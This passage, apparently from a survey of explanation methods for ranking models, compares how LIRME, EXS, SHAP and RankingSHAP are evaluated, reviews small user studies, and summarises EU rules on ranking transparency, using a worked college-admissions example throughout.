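The researchers compared LIRME and EXS on 1,963 documents from MQ2008. EXS did slightly better on a single decision tree, but its order of features had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the reference. On a LambdaMART model, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.14 for both methods, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. According to the text, LIRME won on every measure for LambdaMART, but in the results table EXS has the higher score on one of them. The LambdaMART model had only three trees and an NDCG of 0.066, so it barely ranked the documents, and the result is weak evidence about rankers that people would use.

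*Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* repeated the path-counting test in 2024 with better rankers and more methods. The added methods include local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with every other value in the data and averages the size of the change in score. The table shows Kendall's τ between each method's order of features and the path counts, averaged over documents from about 100 queries per dataset.

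| Method | MQ2008 | MSLR | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| LIRME | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| EXS, based on scores | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| EXS, based on ranks | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LPI, the simplest method, came first or second every time, and the two methods designed for rankings never came first. But the reference is rough, because a feature that appears on many paths gets a high count even if its splits hardly change the score. The rank-based version of EXS is also at a disadvantage because it explains a document's position relative to others, which a path through the trees does not describe.

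Additive rankers seem to offer a cleaner test, because they score a document by adding up the values of separate curves, one per feature. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained an additive ranker on 100 features of the Yahoo data. They treated the height of each curve at a document's value as that feature's true importance. They then explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and measured how many of each explanation's top k features were also in the true top k, for k up to 100.

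They had also designed four new variants of LIME, which differ in how they generate altered copies of a document. With 5,000 copies per explanation, three of the variants scored about 2.4 for documents in second place, and the fourth scored 2.1. LIRME, EXS, standard LIME and SHAP all scored between 1.9 and 2.0, and random numbers scored 1.93. A random order should get about half of the maximum, which would put a perfect score near 3.9. If so, even the best variant was only about a quarter of the way from random to perfect. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top features, every method scored close to random numbers.

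SHAP's chance-level result here is more likely due to the reference than to SHAP itself, because a sum of curves is the easiest kind of model for SHAP to explain. In Kat's score, gpa contributes 2.0 points, sat 1.6 and the essay 0.4, so the essay is her least important mark by curve height. Her Shapley values are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.3 because they compare her with the average applicant, and by their size the essay ties with gpa as her most important mark. Exact Shapley values would therefore fail this test.

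The heights are also partly arbitrary. If the college gave everyone five more points for the essay, the essay would become the largest part of every score, but the order would stay the same. Subtracting from each curve its average over the documents would remove this problem.

The features they picked also indicate that the methods were probably measuring something other than curve height. For the documents in second place, Rahnama and colleagues list the ten features that each method most often ranked among its top ten. Features 2, 20, 58 and 89 are on the lists for LIRME, score-based EXS, LIME and SHAP, but none of them is on the reference's list. Four methods would not agree like this if they were picking features at random.

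### Comparing an estimate with a better estimate

RankingSHAP's values are Shapley values for a stated outcome, so there is one correct answer, but computing it exactly would take far too long with 46 or 136 features. In their 2024 preprint, Heuss and colleagues therefore built a reference from 65,536 (2¹⁶) samples of hidden features and replacement rows for each list. They chose this number because it made the results of repeated runs similar enough.

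The table shows how many places, on average, a feature was from its position in the reference order. "Averaged SHAP" is the mean of the separate explanations for the top five documents.

| Method | MQ2008: top 3 | top 10 | all 46 | MSLR: top 3 | top 10 | all 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 22.3 | 36.8 |
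| Averaged SHAP | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 33.3 |
| Random numbers | 21.1 | 18.6 | 15.3 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 45.3 |

RankingSHAP was bound to do well, because the reference is the same quantity computed with more samples. The benchmark tests only how good the approximation is, so it leaves open whether Shapley values are the right way to divide the credit and whether Kendall's τ is the right outcome to explain.

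The benchmark is still useful to people who have already chosen RankingSHAP. The first few features in RankingSHAP's explanations are close to where they should be, but over all 136 features of MSLR, the average error is more than half of what random numbers would give. Most of those features probably have values so close to zero that their order is noise, so a reader should ignore the lower part of the list.

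Heuss and colleagues also compared the values themselves, and the methods that explain single scores gave odd results. On MSLR, averaged SHAP differed from the reference by 0.17 per feature, while random numbers differed from it by only 0.0005. The distance between averaged SHAP and the reference means little, because the first is measured in points of score and the second in units of τ.

### Hiding the features and ranking again

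For the 2025 version, Heuss and colleagues used tests that need no reference values. A preservation check keeps only an explanation's top features, and a deletion check masks only those features. These checks are much like the validity and completeness measures of Singh and colleagues. Heuss describes the tests in full.

Using only RankingSHAP's top ten features, the ranker produced an order with a τ of about 0.7 to the original on MQ2008 and 0.6 on MSLR. Masking those ten features lowered τ to below 0.2 on MQ2008 and below 0.4 on MSLR. Ten features are only 7% of the total on MSLR, so RankingSHAP had identified a small group that accounts for much of the ranking.

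The greedy search from Singh and colleagues beat RankingSHAP on the preservation check, the measure that search is designed to maximise. RankingSHAP beat every other method on the deletion check, including ShaRP's explanations averaged over the list. Masking the features RankingSHAP rated most important also changed the documents' exposure three to five times as much as masking random features.

Both checks use an explanation only to select features, so they ignore the size of its numbers. For the eight applicants, RankingSHAP assigns 0.50 to the essay, 0.40 to sat and 0.10 to gpa. An explanation that assigned them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 would put the features in the same order and get identical results, although it would badly mislead a reader about how much sat matters.

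A method can also do best on a test because it works in much the same way as the test. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* replaced the features that each method rated least important with their average values and measured how much a document's score changed, with smaller changes being better. On MSLR, LPI scored 0.07, SHAP 3.77 and random numbers 109. On Yahoo, LPI scored a perfect 0. LPI itself replaces feature values and measures the change in score, so it gives a zero to any feature whose replacement never changes the score. Many of Yahoo's 699 features probably have no effect on a given document's score, and the test mostly rewards finding them.

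When the researchers replaced the most important features instead, SHAP did best on MQ2008, LPI on MSLR and LIME on Yahoo. No method was best on all the datasets and measures.

### Rebuilding the outcome from the explanation

One can also use the explanation to predict the ranker's output. For a Shapley explanation of a rank, one adds up the contributions. Kat starts from an average rank of 3.71, and her contributions move her up 1.10 places and down 0.83 and 2.55, which puts her sixth, apart from rounding. This check exposes poor sampling. In the census data from Alaska, the contributions that Pliatsika and colleagues estimated by sampling gave ranks that were off by about 20 places on average, and by more than 500 when the program skipped the larger subsets.

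However, the check tests only the total. If a programming error swapped the contributions of Kat's gpa and essay, the sum would still be right, but Kat would wrongly conclude that her excellent school marks had ruined her chances.

Predicting the ranker's output from the individual numbers in an explanation is a stricter test, but the method of prediction has to suit the type of explanation. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* measures what it calls Fidelity by multiplying each feature's value by its importance, adding up the products and taking the squared difference from the ranker's score. Random numbers did best on this measure on MQ2008 and Yahoo, with 8.66 and 8.54, which surprised the researchers.

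The likely reason is that the paper treats high Fidelity as good, even though it defines Fidelity as an error, so low values should be good. When lower values are ranked as better, random numbers come last on both datasets. Rank-based EXS comes first on both, as does LPI on MSLR.

Even with the direction corrected, the measure wrongly penalises SHAP. Multiplying the college's weights by Dia's marks gives her score of 4.4, so the weights pass perfectly. Multiplying her Shapley values by her marks gives 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.5. The Shapley values are correct, but they are already contributions, so multiplying them by the marks again is a mistake.

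Infidelity, a related measure in the same paper, has a similar flaw. It alters a document and compares the change in the document's score with the product of the explanation and the altered document. If the alteration left Dia's marks unchanged, her score would not change either, but the product of the true weights and her marks would still be 4.4, so the true weights would look wrong. Multiplying the weights by the change in each mark instead would fix this. LIRME and EXS took first place on Infidelity on all three datasets. This is the paper's main evidence for methods designed for rankings, but it is weak, especially because random numbers beat SHAP and LIME on MSLR.

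### Should similar items have similar explanations?

If two items are nearly identical and the ranker treats them alike, their explanations should be alike too. This test needs neither reference values nor masking. Bob and Cal have the same marks, so any explanation based on their marks alone should be the same for both. A method that draws random samples may still give them different explanations.

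The meaning of "similar" matters, since items with neighbouring ranks can have very different records. Eli and Fay are next to each other with the same score, but gpa contributes −0.1 and sat +0.3 to Eli's score, while gpa contributes +0.3 and sat −0.1 to Fay's. A test that compared neighbours in the ranking would count these correct explanations as unstable. Ranks also move in steps, so a tiny difference in marks can sometimes justify a large difference in the explanation of a rank.

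An explanation can also pass a stability test by being uninformative, as when every applicant is told that "the essay matters most". Rahnama and colleagues checked for this by comparing each method's explanations for the documents ranked second and tenth. LIME, LIRME and two versions of EXS named largely the same features for both, and the researchers conclude that these methods make poor use of a document's predicted rank. But the same additive model ranked both documents for the same query, so some of the overlap may be correct.

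Stability under more sampling has the same limitation. A method that gives a different explanation each time is unreliable, but a consistent explanation may still be wrong. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* reports how much the more important half of the features changed as the number of samples grew from 500 to 5,000. SHAP was the most consistent method on MQ2008 and MSLR, and LIME was the most consistent on Yahoo.

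### Testing a counterfactual takes one run

One run of the ranker can confirm or refute a counterfactual explanation. If Kat is told that one more sat point would put her fourth, the college can check by changing her score from 4 to 5 and ranking the applicants again. Similarly, if removing a set of films is supposed to reverse two recommendations, one can remove them and run the ranker again. The coverage figures reported by Varasteh and colleagues measure how often such a reversal happened.

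Attributions cannot be checked this way. Kat's essay contribution of −2.55 places is an average over many hypothetical rankings, and none of them has to show a drop of 2.55 places.

But a successful run shows only that the change is enough, not that it is the smallest one or that it concerns the reason for the item's present position. One more sat point gets Kat into the top four, although her essay did most to keep her out, and two more essay points would also work. Because grades are whole numbers, the college can quickly confirm that no change smaller than one sat point would work. With 136 continuous features, nobody can try every smaller change, so any claim that a change is minimal depends on the search method. The result also holds only for the ranker and the rivals used in the run.

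Rerunning the ranker can also test an explanation that a language model generates for its own ranking, such as that a laptop came first because of its low price. Heuss argues that such self-explanations deserve trust only if they accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. A simple check is to raise the price and rerun the ranking. If the laptop stays first at any price, its low price probably did not decide its position. If it drops, price does affect the ranking, but the model may also have relied on factors missing from the explanation.

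### When features overlap

Faithfulness can conflict with other properties that people want from an explanation. Suppose the college introduces a second admission test, and every applicant gets the same mark in it as in sat. One ranker gives sat a weight of 0.4 and the new test 0. Another does the reverse. Each applicant gets the same score from both rankers, so the data favours neither, and training might produce either one.

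Three requirements for a list of features in order of importance all seem reasonable:

- Faithful: if the ranker relies more on one feature than on another, the list puts that feature higher.
- Stable: rankers that fit the same data equally well get the same list.
- Complete: the list decides the order of every pair of features, without ties.

No list can be faithful, stable and complete for these two rankers. To be faithful, it must put sat above the new test for one ranker and below it for the other. To be stable, it must use the same order for both, and to be complete, it cannot leave the two tests tied. A better algorithm would not help, because the argument does not depend on how the importance is computed. The argument also applies when the features are only nearly identical, as long as training can produce rankers that favour either one.

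Dropping completeness is often the best choice. Masking both tests together gives the pair a single value, which is the same for both rankers. An auditor of one deployed ranker may prefer to give up stability, because the auditor needs to know which test that ranker uses, and this could matter to an applicant with different marks in the two tests.

A method can also give up faithfulness, and some do so without making the choice obvious. If a method must replace a hidden mark with one that fits the marks still visible, the mark on either test can be inferred from the other. The two tests then get equal Shapley values, even though the ranker ignores one of them.

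Web-search features overlap heavily. MQ2008 includes separate counts of the query words in a document's body and in the whole document, and the body usually makes up most of the document. When splitting on either count works almost equally well, a small change in the training data can determine which one LambdaMART uses. An explainer that credits the other count scores lower in the path-counting test, even though that count holds the right kind of information. Some of the disagreement between explainers may come from such overlapping features.

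### Masked items that could not exist

Most of these methods, and many of the tests, have the ranker score made-up items. Heuss notes that SHAP assumes uncorrelated features and produces unrealistic data when features are correlated. In MQ2008, for example, a masked document might keep its own count of 12 query words in the body but take a count of 3 for the whole text from another document. No real document could have these counts, because the whole text includes the body.

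A tree ranker will still produce a score for this document, because each split only compares a number with a threshold. But nothing in training made the ranker's scores for such documents sensible. An explanation that averages over many impossible documents may therefore describe the ranker's behaviour accurately but give a reader little information about how it treats real ones. RankingSHAP gives every document on the list the same replacement value, but this does not prevent the problem, since that value may be incompatible with a document's remaining features.

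Tests that mask features can also give the ranker documents unlike any in its training data. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe this kind of distribution shift as a major concern with tests that alter a model's inputs. If the ranking changes sharply after masking, the masked features may have been important, or the ranker may just handle such documents poorly. When an explainer and a test mask features in the same way, as RankingSHAP and the deletion check do, an explanation may score well partly because both rely on the ranker's behaviour on the same unrealistic documents.

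Training a new ranker without the features in question avoids impossible inputs, but it tests a different ranker. If features overlap, the new ranker can use a near-duplicate of a removed feature and rank almost as well as the original. Sampling replacement values that fit the item's remaining values keeps the items realistic, but it credits features that the ranker never uses.

Unrealistic items matter most when a ranker's owner wants to conceal how it ranks. Heuss lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks among SHAP's limitations. A company could add a component that recognises implausible combinations of values and scores them by a fair rule, while the ranker still discriminates against some real applicants. An audit based on masking would then mostly reflect the fair rule. The company would find it harder to detect and evade an audit that changes one real applicant's recorded sex or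 university and keeps the rest of the record plausible.

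## Which kind of explanation helps people, and with what?

A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. Kat may receive correct Shapley values for her rank and draw the wrong conclusion from them, or she may have wanted to know something else. Only tests with people can show how often this happens, and researchers have run few for rankings, all of them small.

### Explaining ranks or explaining scores

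Pliatsika and colleagues tested whether people understand a ranking better when ShaRP explains ranks instead of scores. They recruited 13 people through their university: six doctoral students, three postdocs, two professors and two research staff. Seven saw explanations of ranks and six saw explanations of scores, all for the computer science departments in CSRankings. Of the 22 questions each person answered, 12 were about the position of a single department, six were about why one department ranked above another, and four were about how the importance of the research areas changed down the list.

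The group with rank explanations answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the other group answered 67%. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.15 in the group with rank explanations and 3.90 in the other.

The difference in accuracy amounts to little more than one question per person. Even if all 286 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 percentage points in favour of score explanations to 17 points in favour of rank explanations. The real uncertainty is greater, because one unusually strong or weak participant affects 22 answers. Both groups had explanations, so the study cannot show whether either kind is better than the published table alone. Pliatsika and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want to repeat the study with more people.

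The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. Several people in the score group said they needed more than one explanation to understand the ranking. One wondered which was better, "1.05 or 1.08", and began to doubt their earlier answers. The score group also expressed more distrust of the ranking and the data.

This distrust, which Pliatsika and colleagues count against score explanations, may have been justified. CSRankings scores go up to 18.36, so departments with 1.05 and 1.08 are practically tied. In a rank explanation, the gap between them counts as a full place, like any other gap, so the reader sees no reason for doubt. Someone choosing between two such departments would be better off knowing how close they are.

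### Predicting the ranker's order

Chowdhury and colleagues gave 30 people a harder task. Each participant saw ten sets of five short passages, which a BERT-based ranker had ordered for a search query. Participants saw only the passages and a bar chart of word attributions, and had to work out the ranker's order and guess the query. The charts came from RankSHAP, three competing methods or random numbers. A language model then rated how similar each guess was to the real query, from 0 to 1.

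| Attributions shown | Kendall's τ with the ranker's order | Pairs in the right order | Similarity of the guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 62% | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 72% | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.47 | 74% | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 76% | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 78% | 0.69 |

Chowdhury and colleagues report that RankSHAP beat the strongest competitor by 19.1% in the ordering task, but that figure is its lead over Rank-LIME. RankingSHAP did better than Rank-LIME, and RankSHAP's lead over it is about 8%. For the guessed queries, they report an advantage of at least 30.9%, but the scores in the table give 19% over RankingSHAP.

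If the methods came up equally often, each average is based on about 60 sets of passages. If scores vary as much as they would for random orders of five passages, two such averages would typically differ by about 0.07 by chance. The 0.04 difference between RankSHAP and RankingSHAP is therefore too small to show which is better. The lead over random numbers is far too large to be chance, so people can get useful information about a ranker from word attributions.

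The study had no group without a chart. Random bars may have misled people who would have done better with the passages alone, so the benefit of an explanation could be smaller than it appears in the table. The task is also closer to a developer's work of predicting what a ranker will do than to ordinary searching, where people know their own query and can see the order.

### Attributes or items?

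No study appears to have compared how well people do with attribute-centred and item-centred explanations of the same ranking, so the evidence on this question is indirect.

In the closest study, *ExDocS* (2021), Polley, Janki and colleagues built a search engine that both explains a single document's position and compares several documents. It reorders ordinary search results using simple evidence, such as how often the query words and related words occur. The explanation for a document shows its evidence as a percentage of the evidence for the best match. The comparison view shows the evidence for several documents side by side.

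Of the 32 people who tried the system, 31 said they understood the explanations of single documents, and 29 said the comparisons showed them why one document ranked above another. The two questions were different, so these numbers don't show which kind of explanation works better. Participants also judged their own understanding, and 30 of them had a background in computer science. They found the system's explanations easier to interpret than those of EXS, although the statistical test seems to have used only ten ratings that differed between the two systems.

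The engine's explanations are accurate because it ranks by the simple evidence they describe, but ranking this way gives worse results. On a standard test collection, NDCG fell from 0.554 for the original results to 0.462 for the best explainable version.

*Evaluation of the User-Centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders* found that most participants preferred straightforward, concise explanations to comparative ones. This is some evidence that contrastive explanations don't suit everyone, contrary to what the psychological research behind the proposal by Castelnovo and colleagues might suggest. But a recruiter choosing between two candidates has more reason to read a longer comparison than someone picking a film, who loses little by choosing badly.

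### Liking an explanation and learning from it

How an explanation looks can change people's opinion of it even when its content stays the same. In *Visual or Textual*, Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 users of a system that recommends videos and articles to students. Students mark the concepts they have not understood, and the system looks for material on similar topics. Every participant saw the reasons for the recommendations once as coloured charts and once as text, with the same similarity scores in both.

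| Rating | Text | Charts | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | No |
| Transparency (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | No |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | Yes |

When asked directly, 46 of the 54 participants preferred the charts, mostly because they were quicker to take in. Some who preferred text said they didn't have to guess what a graphic meant. The most detailed explanations listed every key phrase with its similarity scores, and two thirds of the participants considered them unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video.

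Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that charts foster "appropriate trust", meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Their questionnaire measured only how willing participants were to rely on the system, and no task required participants to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Charts that made people trust every recommendation more, including the bad ones, would have produced the same result.

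Users can also perform worse with the explanations they prefer. Ul Ain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users preferred visual explanations, but those without expertise performed better with text. An eye-tracking study, *When recommendations are explainable*, found that graphics can undermine the benefits of combining several kinds of explanation.

The survey *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) found that results differed even between explanations with the same properties, sometimes within one article. Some of the studies it covers used made-up recommendations and explanations instead of a working recommender. A designer can't simply look up the best format and will have to test explanations on the people who will use them, preferably with tasks that have right answers.

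### Who is asking?

Al Hazwani and colleagues identified three groups of people who need explanations of rankings: end users, data analysts and model developers. They based these groups on earlier research and real applications, and ordered them by how complex an explanation each needs. The people who are ranked and the auditors who check a ranker have their own needs.

End users make decisions using a finished ranking. A shopper may ask why one laptop is first and whether to trust that placement. A short comparison on request would answer this, such as "It costs $100 less than the second laptop and has the same memory." *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Juneja, Lamba and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with people without technical training, who did not always look for explanations or understand them. They wanted explanations mostly for complex or critical tasks.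 They found Google's explanations too obvious, but valued being able to contest the results. An explanation beside every item would therefore mostly add clutter.

Data analysts, including journalists looking for bias in public rankings, study many items at once to draw general conclusions. A journalist writing about CSRankings might ask whether the same research areas matter throughout the list. ShaRP's attributions, grouped by rank, would show this. If the journalist suspects that the publisher chose the weights to favour someone, it would help to know how stable the ranking is under other reasonable weights. TRIVEA is also meant for analysts, but only four researchers have given feedback on it.

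Model developers want to find and fix faults, so they need to see inside the model. If the college discovered that Kat, in sixth place, was the only applicant worth admitting, the developer would see from RankSHAP's negative value for the essay that this feature made the order worse. If the ranker is a sum of curves, the developer can then plot the essay curve to see which grades add too much to the score.

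When the ranked items are people, such as applicants, they care about their own rank. Kat wants to know what would have got her an interview, and the most direct answer is a counterfactual explanation, which tells her that one more sat point would have been enough. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, caution that such an answer tells people what result they need but not how to achieve it. They propose recommending actions instead, chosen with a causal model of what each action would change. For example, reading more might improve both Kat's essay and her sat mark, which a counterfactual that treats the two marks separately would miss. Even good advice can become outdated when rivals improve, and some of it will help people game the ranking.

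Auditors ask whether a ranker treats some people unfairly. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023) looks for groups with a disproportionate share of the top places, then combines the Shapley values of their members to see which attributes are responsible. In one group, students whose mothers had only a primary education, the values for some attributes, such as the father's education, were positive for some members and negative for others. A group average can hide these differences, so auditors also need explanations for individual members. They can then test for direct discrimination by changing a single applicant's recorded sex or race.

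### What each kind gives up

The table lists the main trade-offs. Entries marked M are based on measurement, and entries marked A are based on argument. The scope has no label because it follows from the definitions.

| Explanation | Scope | Reading effort | Help in deciding what to do | Computing cost | What it reveals about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of attributes overall | The whole ranking | Low: one number per attribute (A) | Useful for choosing weights, little use to an applicant (A) | Low for weights and participation (A) | Only totals and averages (A) |
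| Attribution for one list | One list | Readers of word charts ordered 78% of pairs correctly (M) | Useful for finding faults, little use to an applicant (A) | High: every step re-ranks the list (A) | Little, unless the list is very short (A) |
| Attribution for one item's rank | One item among its rivals | Readers answered 73% of questions correctly (M) | Limited: the largest value may belong to a mark that cannot rise (A) | 0.02 seconds for CSRankings, 33 minutes for the Alaskan census data (M) | Mostly averages (A) |
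| Comparison of two items | Two items | 29 of 32 people said they understood it (M) | Some: it shows where the rival is ahead (A) | 0.003 seconds for CSRankings, 2.5 seconds for the Alaskan data (M) | Possibly the rival's whole record (A) |
| Counterfactual | One item and one target | Low: one sentence (A) | High, if the person can make the change (A) | One run to check, often many to find (A) | The score needed to get in (A) |

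The running times come from the same tests by Pliatsika and colleagues, so readers can compare them. The measured entries for reading effort come from three studies with different tasks, so they are not comparable. The column on deciding what to do has no measured entries because none of these studies followed people who acted on an explanation.

We can use the college's formula to check some of the entries on privacy. Suppose the college tells Dia why she ranks above Eli by giving her the exact margin terms: +0.4 for gpa, −0.4 for sat and +0.2 for the essay. If the weights are public, she can divide each term by its weight and subtract the result from her own mark to find that Eli has a 4 in gpa, a 5 in sat and a 3 in the essay.

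A counterfactual reveals less, but it can still reveal another applicant's score. Suppose Kat learns that she would need at least one more sat point or two more essay points to get an interview, and that ties count against her. One more essay point would give her 4.2, which isn't enough, and two would give her 4.4, which is. The formula produces only multiples of 0.2, so she can work out that the applicant in fourth place scored exactly 4.2. Six combinations of marks produce that score, so she still doesn't know which marks the applicant got.

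The college could compare Kat with the average of the four interviewees, which would keep the advantages of a comparison without exposing anyone. Their average marks are 4.25 in gpa, 4.75 in sat and 4.25 in the essay. Relative to them, Kat gains 0.30 points through her gpa and loses 0.30 through her sat and 0.45 through her essay. The first two cancel out, so the essay accounts for the entire gap between her score and their average. With only one or two interviewees, even an average would reveal too much about them.

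### What European law requires

European Union law has separate rules for telling the public how a ranking works and for telling people about their own cases. Among the rules for informing the public, the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires online marketplaces and search engines to state the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. It mainly protects the businesses being ranked, such as hotels on a booking site. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do the same for their recommender systems and to describe any options users have for changing the parameters. Consumer law has a similar rule for websites where shoppers can search the products of several sellers.

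These rules require attribute-centred explanations. A booking site might say that price, location and guest ratings determine the order, and that price counts most. It does not have to publish its algorithm or explain why a particular hotel ranks ninth.

"Relative importance" can mean an attribute's weight or its influence on the actual ranking. If these rules applied to the college, it could truthfully say that gpa and sat count twice as much as the essay, and applicants would underestimate the essay. A notice that gave both weights and influence would be much harder to misread.

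The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, and the title of the Council of the EU's compromise text of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still lists it for repeal. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, writes that most of the regulation would be repealed, on the grounds that the Digital Services Act has made much of it redundant. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site Netzpolitik. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the duty remains in force for now.

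The consumer rule is also under revision. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the directive on unfair commercial practices and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), individuals can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing only a mathematical formula does not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A counterfactual explanation provides this kind of information,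 such as that Kat would have been fourth with one more sat point.

The right does not apply if the college's staff read every application and make up their own minds, because the decision is then not fully automated. But the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when others rely heavily on it. Under the 2025 judgment, an organisation that wants to withhold information to protect other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

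The Digital Omnibus would also affect this right. Rijo reports that organisations could refuse or charge for requests for personal data that they judge abusive. *Digitaler Omnibus* notes that Uber drivers have used requests for personal data to defend their rights as workers, and cites a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the proposal to weaken employees' data protection.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, to give the organisations that use these systems enough information to interpret the output. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation adopted in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.
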